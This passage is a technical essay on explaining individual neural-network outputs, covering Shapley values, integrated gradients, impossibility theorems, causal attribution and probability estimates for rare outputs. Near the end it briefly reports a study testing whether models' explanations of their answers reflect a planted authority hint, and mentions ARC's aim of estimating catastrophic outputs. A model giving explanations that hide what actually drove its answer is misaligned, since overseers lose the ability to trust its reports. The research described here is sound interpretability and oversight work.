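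Yet switching off one input changes the output of the network that needs both, but not the output of the other network. How the inputs combine, which statisticians call their interaction, is surely relevant to why the output was 1, but the attributions are the same for both networks.

The example network's decision has the same problem. The shares of 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 add up to 1, but they don't predict what happens when one input changes. Subtracting the share of *a* from the output gives 1/3, but switching *a* to 0 gives an output of 0. Subtracting the share of *c* gives 4/3, but switching *c* to 0 leaves the output at 1.

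An attribution to the inputs also leaves out how the output was computed. The axiom of implementation invariance requires this, because it gives the same attributions to any two programs that always produce the same output. For example, one program might compute the example network's score and check whether it is positive, while another might check whether at least two of the conditions *a* = 1, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0 hold. They always make the same decision, so their attributions must be the same. Attribution graphs describe the intermediate steps, but their attributions still add up when much of the total passes through error nodes, which represent computation the graph doesn't explain.

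A defender of attributions can reply that no explanation answers every question, and that how a network behaves on other inputs is a separate matter. This is a fair reply about the mechanism, which many people don't ask about, but it works less well for interactions. Whether the output would still have been 1 without *a* is a question about this output, and according to Woodward, something counts as an explanation because it answers questions like this.

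### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves a general theorem about this weakness. The theorem concerns what someone can learn from an attribution about how the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay the same. For example, a loan applicant might want to know whether a higher income would raise or lower her predicted chance of default.

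She has two hypotheses about how the output behaves near her input and chooses between them by looking only at the attributions. Her rule's specificity is the probability that it correctly keeps the first hypothesis, in the worst case among models where that hypothesis is true. Its sensitivity is the probability that it correctly rejects the first hypothesis, in the worst case among models where the second one is true. The theorem states that

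specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives 1/2 for each, and always giving the same answer gives 1 for one and 0 for the other. No rule for reading the attributions can guarantee anything better.

The theorem makes these assumptions:

- **The method.** It has the summation property and is linear. Linearity here means that if a model just adds up separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function and its own baseline. SHAP and integrated gradients both qualify.
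- **The inputs.** The feature varies continuously, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the small interval that the applicant is asking about.
- **The models.** The network could have any of a rich class of functions, which can combine the behaviour in question inside the interval with straight-line pieces outside it. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

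The proof constructs models that behave differently near the input but get the same attribution. Suppose two models each depend on the same single feature, which has the value 1 and a baseline of 0. In the first model, the output equals the feature. In the second, the output rises from 0 to 1.1 as the feature goes from 0 to 0.9, then falls, passing through 1 when the feature is 1. Both models output 1 on the input and 0 on the baseline, so the feature's attribution is 1 in both. But raising the feature slightly above 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

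If we bend the first model's line far from the input so that it also outputs 1 at the baseline, the attribution becomes 0, even though the model behaves the same near the input. In general, the summation property makes an attribution depend on the model's output at the baseline, and a flexible model can output almost anything there, whatever it does near the input.

The theorem therefore shows that a positive attribution does not guarantee that raising the feature would raise the output, and that an attribution of zero does not guarantee that the feature makes no difference. Researchers commonly make both inferences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite, for example, a 2021 study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

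However, it doesn't show that an attribution wrongly divides the difference from the baseline. It also allows exceptions when more is known about the model. For instance, attributions give the right answer if the model is linear. The plain gradient, which uses no baseline, is reliable for small enough changes.

Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons not to dismiss the worst case by assuming that training rarely produces such functions. First, they studied the simple models *axⁿ* − *x*, drawing *a* from a normal distribution, and showed that for an input of 1 and a suitable baseline, the attribution has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. Second, they ran experiments on real data, using five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each and picked 20 test examples. They moved each tested feature up and down by as much as a tenth of its range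 and checked whether the attributions had indicated how the output changed.

SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME were sometimes much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on the images. For integrated gradients, a baseline of all zeros generally did worse than one that set every feature to its minimum, but nobody could have known beforehand which to choose.

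These experiments test small changes, whereas SHAP and integrated gradients compare the input with a baseline that may be far away. In that sense the test is unfair to these methods. But people use them to decide what an applicant should change, so the experiments test a use that occurs in practice.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the network again. One of their examples tests whether changing the ten pixels that contain a watermark by 5% can alter the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the pixels do, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false positives. That is a lot of runs for one question, but a small network can do them quickly.

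### Which Shapley values

Shapley values are popular in large part because they have been proven to be the only attributions with certain good properties. Sundararajan and Najmi object that these proofs apply only after someone has decided how to define the network's output when some of its inputs are missing. They call the uniqueness proof "meaningless" because researchers have defined this output in many ways and obtained very different attributions.

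They also found a gap in the proof behind Lundberg and Lee's claim that local accuracy, missingness and consistency single out Shapley values without a separate symmetry axiom. Suppose a network multiplies three inputs that are all 1 this time but are almost always 0. If we always learn the inputs in the same order, the expected output stays close to 0 until we learn the last one, which then gets nearly all the credit. This method has all three properties, but it differs from Shapley values, which give each input about a third of the credit.

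The most serious examples concern attributions based on conditional expectations, which give credit to an input the network ignores if it is correlated with one the network uses. In one, a network squares *y* and ignores *x*. Nearly all the data have *x* = 1 and *y* equal to 1 or 2, so the average output is about 2.5. On the rare input where both are 5, the output is 25. Each input gets half the difference, 11.25, because knowing either one is enough to identify the rare case. An auditor checking that a network does not use an applicant's sex could therefore see a large attribution to sex even though the network ignores it.

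Real data often make this worse. If every feature of an input has a value that occurs nowhere else in the training data, as can easily happen with incomes or blood measurements, any one of them identifies the case, so all of them get equal credit. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progress of diabetes from ten features. The model used only three, but the conditional method also gave credit to the other seven.

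One version of Shapley values replaces missing inputs with their values in a single baseline, and it is provably the only method that satisfies a certain list of axioms about the model itself. Replacing one of those axioms with another makes integrated gradients the unique method instead, which can change the attributions. For example, if a network cubes the sum of two inputs, with values 5 and 1 and a baseline of zero, the output is 216. Integrated gradients divides this into 180 and 36, in proportion to the inputs, while Shapley values divide it into 170 and 46. The July 2026 survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still sorts Shapley methods by how they value missing features and whether they allow for dependence between features.

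### Irrelevant features that outrank relevant ones

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argue against Shapley values on different grounds. They call a feature relevant to an output if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. On (1,1,1), the example network's only minimal sufficient set is {*a*, *b*}, so *c* is irrelevant, although its average-baseline Shapley value is −1/6.

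That share is smaller than the others, but in one of their functions an irrelevant input gets the largest share. The function has four inputs and outputs 1 when the fourth is 1 and exactly two of the first three are 1. On (1,1,1,1) it outputs 0, and the first three inputs guarantee this whatever the fourth is. If all inputs are equally likely, each of the first three gets a Shapley value of about −0.12, and the fourth gets 0.17.

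In another of their functions, an input that belongs to a minimal sufficient set gets 0, because learning it raises the expected output in some orders and lowers it equally in others, while an irrelevant input gets 1/12. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that misleading cases exist for any number of inputs above two or three. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves, among other results, that an irrelevant input can get the largest score.

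The examples are correct, but they refute Shapley values only for someone who wants to know which inputs guaranteed the output. The fourth input's positive share makes sense because the output can be 1 only if that input is 1. The input therefore counted against the output of 0, even though it couldn't have prevented it. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) had already described Shapley values and minimal sufficient sets as two equally valid targets. Shapley values average a feature's importance over a range of complete inputs, while minimal sufficient sets concern a single one. The mistake is to rank features by one target and interpret the ranking as if it came from the other.

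In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva anticipated the objection that other definitions of Shapley values exist, and replied that their definition is the well-established one, which Lundberg and Lee also used. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), a later paper in the same line of work, narrows the criticism from Shapley values themselves to the way earlier methods value a set of inputs.

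*The Explanation Game* (2025) takes its replacement method for valuing sets of inputs from the study of voting, where a group of voters either wins or loses. A set has a value of 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 if it does not, and Shapley's formula then divides the 1 among the inputs. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) states the requirement behind such corrections, which is that a feature's score must be zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant.

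| Input explained | Usual Shapley values, average baseline | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Example network, (1,1,1) | 1/3, 1/3, −1/6 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Huang and Marques-Silva's function, (1,1,1,1) | −0.12, −0.12, −0.12, 0.17 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 |

The corrected scores work as intended and still always add up to 1, but they divide something other than the output. Adding an input to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, so no corrected score can be negative, and the scores can't show that a condition counteracted the output. The customer with the missed payment would see a score of 0 for it.

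### Tests of attributions

An attribution can sum to the output and still credit the wrong features, so researchers have looked for other tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) replaced a trained image network's weights with random ones, which should greatly change any explanation of what the network had learned. For some popular methods, the highlighted pixels hardly changed, so those explanations depended mostly on the image. Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient, because an attribution can depend on the weights and still be wrong.

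Sara Hooker and colleagues tested attributions in 2019 by removing the pixels with the highest scores, retraining the network on the altered images and measuring how much accuracy it lost. Without retraining, accuracy could fall simply because the altered images were unlike those the network was trained on. Many popular methods, including integrated gradients, were no better than random choice at finding important pixels, although some versions that averaged over many noisy copies of the image were better. The retrained network may rely on different pixels from the original, so the test shows which pixels contain information about the label, not necessarily which ones the original network used.

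In 2021, Ramaravind Mothilal and colleagues proposed a test that uses the original network. To test whether the top-ranked features are necessary, a program tries to change the output by altering only those features. To test whether they are sufficient, it holds them fixed and tries to change the output by altering the others. On three datasets about income and credit, the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest were often neither necessary nor sufficient.

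This happens in the example network, where *a* and *c* have the largest integrated gradients for the score by size, 2 and −2. Holding both at 1 doesn't guarantee the output, because switching *b* to 0 reverses it. Holding *a* and *b* at 1 does guarantee it. The attribution is correct for the score, but its two largest values don't identify the pair that guarantees the decision.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) report in *The Attribution Impossibility* that retraining a model with a different random seed made feature rankings unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. For example, if income and debt ratio carry nearly the same information, one training run may rely mostly on income and the next mostly on debt ratio. They prove that no ranking can always reflect the individual model, stay stable under retraining and rank every feature. They call a ranking "complete" if it ranks every feature,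 which is a different property from attributions summing to the output.

This result concerns importance averaged over many inputs, so it bears only indirectly on a single output. If the ranking changes when the model changes, each ranking may still be correct for its own model. The change doesn't matter to a customer who asks why this model refused her, but the bank can't present the ranking as a fact about what makes borrowers risky. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both completeness and linearity, so Caraker and colleagues are wrong to describe the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as showing that the two can't coexist.

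For language models, some of the most direct evidence comes from changing parts inside the network, as Ameisen and colleagues did to test their attribution graphs. The results were fairly encouraging, but they provide little evidence about scores for the words of a prompt. Bilodeau and colleagues' proof doesn't directly cover those scores either, because it requires continuous inputs and words are discrete, although they expect the result to hold for discrete inputs with more than a few values.

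### Attributions as statistics of a function

Perhaps critics expect too much of attributions. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) compares an explanation with a statistic such as a mean, which reduces a large dataset to one number. Nobody calls a country's mean income false for leaving out how unequal incomes are, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that most people earn about that much. Similarly, an attribution reduces a complicated function to a few numbers, and the useful question is what we can learn from them.

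On this view, the summation property is a mathematical fact about a statistic and does not guarantee that the explanation is complete. The failures that Bilodeau and colleagues found are then errors of interpretation, like reading a p-value as the probability that a hypothesis is true.

However, Bordt and colleagues want every statistic to have a clear relationship to some question that people ask, and they think attribution methods fail this standard. They argue that these methods are all supposed to show which features were important, but give such different answers that they can't all be measuring the same thing. They think anchors meet the standard, and so do counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have altered the output.

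That may judge any one method too strictly. The Shapley value of 1/3 for *a* measures how much learning *a* changes the expected output on average, but hardly anyone wants to know this. Someone who wants to know whether *a* was needed, or what would happen without it, needs a different statistic.

The methods also disagree little when the network is nearly linear. According to *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025), if a model is sufficiently smooth, any attribution that has the summation property, sensitivity and linearity and doesn't change abruptly equals the gradient times the input, plus a remainder. For a linear model, the remainder is zero. For other networks, agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because gradient times input can miss a feature that mattered, as it does when a function has levelled off.

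### Adding the interactions

If an attribution leaves out interactions, we can give them their own numbers. For the example network's decision with the baseline (0,0,0), we first assign each input the effect it has alone. We then assign each pair its joint effect minus the two separate effects, and assign the remainder to all three inputs together.

| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *a* and *b* | *a* and *c* | *b* and *c* | All three |
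|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

These seven terms add up to 1, as the Shapley values did, but they also give the right output for every other input. On (1,0,1), for example, we add the terms for *a*, for *c* and for the pair, which gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If we divide each term equally among its inputs, we get back the Shapley values of 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3, but we lose the information about the other outputs.

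An explanation with a term for every combination of inputs omits nothing about how the output depends on them, but it is about as long as the table of outputs it summarises. A 1,000-token prompt has 499,500 pairs of tokens and more than 166 million groups of three.

Jessica, a writer for a statistics blog at Columbia University, describes a talk in which Ulrike von Luxburg made this point with a theorem. Von Luxburg's paper with Bordt defines n-Shapley values, which include interactions among up to *n* features. They describe a function faithfully once *n* is at least the size of its largest interaction. People can read such a description if the interactions involve only one or two features. A deep network may have interactions among very many features, which makes the faithful description unreadable. A description short enough to read then averages over an enormous number of feature combinations.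 A few terms may be enough for some networks, but someone would have to check this for the output being explained.

### Counterfactual Shapley values

Interaction terms describe how the output depends on the inputs, but not how the inputs depend on one another. For example, a bank's network may take a customer's income and savings as inputs, and her income affects her savings. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, want attributions to include such effects. They start from a structural causal model, a set of equations describing how each variable is determined by other variables and by unobserved background conditions.

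The effect of a set of variables is how different the outcome would have been if those variables had taken the values they have in a randomly drawn case, with the background conditions of the actual case unchanged. If the set contains only income, for example, savings can change in response. A variable's contribution is the extra difference it makes when it joins a set, and its counterfactual Shapley value is the average of that contribution over every order in which the variables can be added. These values add up to the effect of all the variables together.

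When the inputs are independent and don't affect one another, this method gives the same numbers as before, which are 1/3, 1/3 and −1/6 for the example network's decision. The numbers can differ when inputs are related. Suppose again that the network ignores a fourth input *d*, which always equals *a* because both have the same cause. Shapley values with conditional expectations give *d* a share of about 0.15, but its counterfactual Shapley value is 0, because changing *d* would not change *a* or the output.

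Lee and colleagues require that a variable that could not have affected the outcome get an attribution of zero, which they call causal admissibility. They also want only such variables to get zero, as far as possible, but they prove this only for almost all causal models. The exceptions include cases where effects cancel exactly, as in Huang and Marques-Silva's function, where a relevant input gets zero.

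Counterfactual Shapley values require more information than other attribution methods. Anyone who has a network's weights knows its equations, but not the equations that link income to savings, and several causal models usually fit the same data. In an experiment with images of coloured digits, Lee and colleagues could give only a range for each value.

Their last requirement is that unusual causes get more credit than normal ones. In their example, lightning strikes a tree and starts a forest fire. The fire also needed oxygen, but a case drawn at random would almost certainly have had oxygen too, so oxygen gets a value near zero. Most people would also leave it out of their explanation. The values still add up to the output, even though oxygen gets almost none of the total and the fire could not have burned without it.

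## Which probability a report could state, and how it would be found

A report on a single output can list attributions without giving any probability, because an attribution, such as 2 for *a*, is an amount of score. If the report does give a probability, the figure could be the chance the model assigned to the output before drawing it. It could also be the chance that the output stays the same while the cited inputs keep their values and the others vary. Or it could be the amount by which the output's chance changes when someone alters a part inside the network.

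### Three numbers for one output

Suppose the example network's program computes −2*c* in a separate internal unit, then adds the result to the rest of the score. On the input (1,1,1), this unit holds −2, and a programmer can overwrite that value with 0.

| Number | Value for output 1 on (1,1,1) | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling probability | 0.62 | Predict how often the same input will give the same output |
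| Persistence probability, holding *a* at 1 | 3/4 | Predict the output on other inputs where *a* is 1 |
| Effect of overwriting the unit for *c* with 0 | +0.30 | Predict what will happen if a developer removes that unit |

One of these probabilities can be high when another is not. Multiplying the example network's whole formula by 10 would raise the sampling probability on (1,1,1) above 99%, but the persistence probability for the decision without sampling would still be 3/4. The 99% would therefore not mean that *a* nearly determines the output.

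The sampling probability is easiest to find when the output is a single token, because the program calculates it anyway. But people usually ask about something broader, such as why a model refused a request. A great many texts count as refusals, so someone has to run the model repeatedly and count them. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) describes such counts for 15 tasks with random answers, such as naming a lucky number. For each task and model, the researchers used 100 different openings, from "drum roll... your lucky number is:" to "According to my calculations, the number is", and collected 2,000 usable answers to each. They kept the 100 distributions separate because the wording of the opening can change the probabilities, which means that a sampling probability applies to one exact prompt.

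Izza and colleagues place a bound on the persistence probability when they compute δ-relevant sets. Calculating this probability requires an assumption about how the other inputs vary.

The effect of altering a component depends on the value that replaces the original, much as an attribution depends on its baseline. Overwriting the unit for *c* with 0 raises the chance of a 1 from 0.62 to 0.92, while overwriting it with −1, its average over all eight inputs, raises the chance only to 0.82. Researchers use both kinds of replacement, so a report has to state which one it used.

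A probability can also measure how good an explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines an explanation's accuracy as the probability of the observed data if the explanation is true. For the eight rows of the example network's table, the explanation "the output matches *a* three times out of four" gives the outputs a joint probability of about 0.011, compared with 0.004 for tossing a coin on every row and 1 for the full formula. The joint probability helps someone choose between explanations, but it isn't the probability of any one output.

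### How the other inputs vary

The probability of 3/4 comes from assuming that *b* and *c* are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever *a* is. If *a* and *b* are always equal, then holding *a* at 1 means *b* is also 1, so the probability is 1.

Suppose the network decides on loans, and *a* and *b* are always equal in the bank's records. Both are 1 for a fifth of customers and 0 for the rest, and *c* is 1 for half of each group. The bank could hold *a* at 1 and vary the other inputs in any of three ways.

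| Reference distribution | How it chooses *b* and *c* | Probability of output 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Every combination equally often | 0.75 |
| Marginal | From the records of all customers, ignoring *a* | 0.60 |
| Data-conditional | From the records of customers with *a* = 1 | 1 |

All three figures are correct for the same network, input and cited fact. Stating the distribution answers Humphreys's objection to probabilities that leave out factors.

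The uniform and marginal figures are below 1 only because they include the input (1,0,1), which matches no customer of the bank. The network was never trained on inputs like this, so its output there may be largely arbitrary. The problem grows with the number of input variables. For example, a program that varies age and length of employment separately will run the network on a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

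Language models have the same problem if a program chooses each word separately. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, drew every token independently because they needed distributions they could specify exactly. Their sample of "English words" includes the run "responsive employees ground on stone various". Even an exact probability over such text may be little evidence of how the model treats sentences people write.

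The data-conditional distribution avoids impossible customers, but it can hide what the output depends on. Its probability of 1 suggests that *a* is enough to secure a loan, although the output also depends on *b*. If the bank begins to attract customers with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, those who also have *c* = 1 will be refused. Another problem is that the records may contain no other matching inputs. If an explanation cites ten words of a long prompt, there may be no other recorded prompt with those words in the same places. Someone would then have to fill in the other words, probably with another language model, and the probability would partly depend on that model.

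Data-conditional figures suit a reader who wants to predict decisions about the bank's present customers. The marginal figure is better for finding out whether *a* is enough to secure the loan without *b*. The bank could easily give both, and readers would see from the gap between 1 and 0.60 that *a* usually occurs with something else that affects the decision.

### How many runs an estimate needs

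The example network has few enough inputs for us to count rows. For a larger one, a program has to estimate the probability from random runs, as with the random forests. The number of runs it needs comes from Hoeffding's inequality. After *n* independent runs, the chance that the observed share differs from the true probability by ε or more is at most

2*e*^(−2*n*ε²).

For the error to have at most a 5% chance of exceeding 0.05, *n* has to be 738. Even an outsider who can only send inputs to a commercial model could afford that many runs for one claim.

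Suppose the output stays the same in 701 of the 738 runs, a share of 0.95. With 95% confidence, the true probability is between 0.90 and 1, so the runs don't support a claim that it is at least 0.95. This interval also accounts only for random sampling error. If the bank draws its inputs uniformly, more runs will bring its estimate closer to 0.75, even though the probability for its actual customers is 1.

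When failures are rare, a different calculation gives a much tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality. If an output fails to persist with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* runs without a failure we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 738 runs, that is about 0.4%.

Even millions of test runs without a failure give only a weak guarantee for a widely used system. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million inputs takes about 3 million runs without one, and a service handling 100 million requests a day could still fail up to 100 times daily at that rate.

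Wu and Hilton wanted to study outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They estimated the true values by running small language models on about 4.3 billion random inputs for each distribution. An output with a probability of 1 in a billion would turn up only about four times in that many inputs, so the estimates are rough at the lower end.

### Estimates from a network's structure

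Suppose that in the example network *c* is always 1, and *a* and *b* are each 1 only once in a thousand inputs, independently of each other. Random sampling would need about a million runs to find one output of 1. But the formula shows that the score is positive only if *a* and *b* are both 1, so anyone who reads it can calculate the probability by multiplying 1/1,000 by 1/1,000.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants algorithms that do this for networks too large for a person to read. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the aim as outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. The algorithm would receive an explanation of the network's structure, written in a formal language, and calculate a probability from it. According to *Competing with sampling*, the explanation could be as large as the network and as hard for a person to understand. Such an explanation is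 very different from "because of *a* and *b*, despite *c*". It is closest to Hempel's view, because it succeeds if the right expectation follows from it.

ARC cares about rare outputs because it hopes to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is low enough. The probability being estimated is a persistence probability with no cited inputs, but the same methods could in principle estimate one for a set of cited inputs.

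Wu and Hilton compared two kinds of method, each limited to 65,536 runs. The first, importance sampling, draws inputs that produce the rare output more often than usual, then weights the results to correct for this. In the example above, a program could independently set *a* and *b* to 1 with probability 1/2 each, so a quarter of its runs would output 1. It would count each of these as 0.000004 instead of 1, because the combination is really 250,000 times rarer than in the sample. The average over all runs would then be one in a million.

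The other kind extrapolates from ordinary runs. One method records the network's last internal state on each of 65,536 random inputs, splits every state into two parts, and combines each first part with each second part. This gives more than 4 billion artificial states, and the program counts how many of them would produce the rare output. The calculation assumes that the two parts are independent, but the method only makes them uncorrelated. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, which can bias the estimate.

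Importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and both did better than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because importance sampling depends on finding inputs that cause the rare output. If those are too hard to find, its estimate will probably be zero.

ARC then turned to simpler networks. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, describes the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that an algorithm using a network's structure can estimate any quantity at least as well as random sampling can.

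*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for this. Its algorithm estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron with random weights over random inputs, without running any inputs through the network. It starts with cumulants that summarize the input distribution and works out how each layer changes them. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve.

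We can try a crude version on the example network, holding *a* at 1 and varying *b* and *c* uniformly. The score then has an average of 1 and a variance of 1.25. A bell curve with these values is above zero with probability 0.81, but the right answer is 0.75. The estimate is off because the score takes only four values, which a bell curve approximates poorly. Tracking higher cumulants reduces such errors but takes more computation.

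For random networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best algorithms of Wu and colleagues were more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation, across amounts spanning seven orders of magnitude. Their error was sometimes more than 100 times smaller, and the algorithms' advantage grew as the output became rarer. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for a network of fixed depth and a sufficiently small target error, their fastest algorithm needs less computation than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. The proof assumes simple polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used a more common function.

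These results are strong, but no one can yet use them to explain a language model's output. The networks were untrained, and their random weights make the distributions inside them unusually regular. Training creates structure that an algorithm would have to find before making its estimates. The inputs also followed a bell curve, which is far easier to specify than the distribution of prompts people send. ARC has since started a public contest to improve the estimates, but it also uses random networks.

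### Comparison with random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain whose signals predicted the emotions in the photographs. They had tested so many places that some were bound to match by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has the same weakness, because many of its methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It proposes running the same method on *B* randomised copies of the network. If *k* of the copies score at least as well as the real network, the p-value is (1 + *k*)/(*B* + 1).

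They applied this to probes, simple classifiers that predict some property from a network's internal numbers. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 20 randomised copies. A random network still passes on information about its input words, and a probe can learn from that. Probes for parts of speech did do significantly better in BERT's middle layers than in the randomised copies.

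With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a layer passes at the usual 5% level only if it beats every copy. That the sentiment probes failed is therefore weak evidence that training added nothing, but it does show that a comparison with guessing was too easy a test.

A similar comparison would improve reports of persistence probabilities. If holding ten cited words fixed keeps the output the same 95% of the time, a reader needs to know how often holding ten random words fixed does the same. For the brain-scan classifier that nearly always answers "no tumor", holding almost any set of pixels fixed would keep the output the same at least 95% of the time.

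Méloux and colleagues also want researchers to report how uncertain an explanation is, using something like a confidence interval. They say that most common methods can't single out one explanation, however much data they use. For the example network's output on (1,1,1), another million runs would make the estimate of 3/4 more precise but wouldn't favour "*a* was 1" over "*b* was 1".

### From an average over prompts to one prompt

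Many experiments alter a component on hundreds of prompts and report the average change. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, warn against using such an average to explain one output. They divide causal questions into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For refusals, the questions would be:

- **Association.** Does some internal activity go along with refusals?
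- **Intervention.** Does changing that activity change how often the model refuses?
- **Counterfactual.** On this prompt, where the model complied, would changing the activity have made it refuse?

Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at a higher one. In the example network, an average can mislead badly. Suppose a researcher sets the unit for *c* to its average, −1, on all eight inputs and measures the chance of a 1.

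| Inputs | Smallest change in the chance of a 1 | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| The four with *c* = 0 | −0.11 | −0.24 |
| The four with *c* = 1 | +0.11 | +0.24 |
| Average of all eight | 0 | 0 |

The average is exactly zero, although the alteration changes the chance on every input, raising it by 0.20 on (1,1,1). An average therefore can't establish the effect on the prompt someone is asking about, which may be large even if the average is zero, or absent even if the average is large.

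Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual claims about a single prompt mostly can't be verified without special data. In one of their examples, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and they ask what it would have written if its fifth layer had held the values it holds for "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's procedure answers such questions in three steps. It infers any unobserved conditions behind the actual run, makes the change, and recalculates with those conditions unchanged. Joshi and colleagues say that the usual experiment, which copies the values across and lets the model continue, does only the second step.

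This seems too pessimistic for a network that someone can rerun. If the prompt and weights are known and the model does not sample, there are no unobserved conditions to infer. If it samples, the researcher can reuse the same random numbers. Méloux and colleagues treat the network as a complete causal model whose only outside conditions are its inputs. On that view, copying the Colosseum values into the Eiffel Tower run gives the answer for that prompt.

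The warning still applies when researchers say that the model's representation of location changed the output, because the experiment replaced everything in the layer and the two prompts differ in more than location. It also applies when researchers call a component necessary after showing only that altering it can change the output.

### What recent papers report

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supported, for instance because researchers wrote that a component "encodes" something when their experiment had measured an average effect. This was a pilot study, and it sorted claims mainly by their verbs, which researchers often use loosely. Readers can't rely on a claim's wording to work out which kind of number it is based on, although the result doesn't mean that half of the findings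 are wrong.

Papers also differ in which probability they report. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* is about training rather than explanation, but its counts are a good example of how to report sampling probabilities. With 2,000 answers for each opening, Hoeffding's inequality puts each estimate within about 0.03 of the true probability at 95% confidence. A reader can use these estimates to predict the model's answers to that opening, but not to a differently worded one.

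Ameisen and colleagues' tests of attribution graphs are of the third kind. They altered features while the model was doing an addition, and the changed answer showed what that alteration did on that prompt. The correlation of 0.72 they found between predicted and measured influences is a reason to trust the graphs in general, but it can't be converted into the probability of a particular answer.

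*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) also reports experiments that altered the inside of models. Each question contained a planted statement in which an authority recommended a specific wrong answer. Because the researchers had planted the statement, they could establish separately that it affected the model's decision. They then tested whether the computation behind the model's explanation of its answer was sensitive to the same statement. With three measures, they found no evidence of this that survived the controls. The paper limits this result to the models and measures tested, and warns that the explanation might still have drawn on the statement in a way the researchers could not detect. A bias learned in training might also be weaker or more spread out than a planted sentence.

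The clearest examples of persistence probabilities are still δ-relevant sets and anchors, which come with a stated bound and a distribution. To apply them to a language model, someone would have to choose which other prompts to consider.
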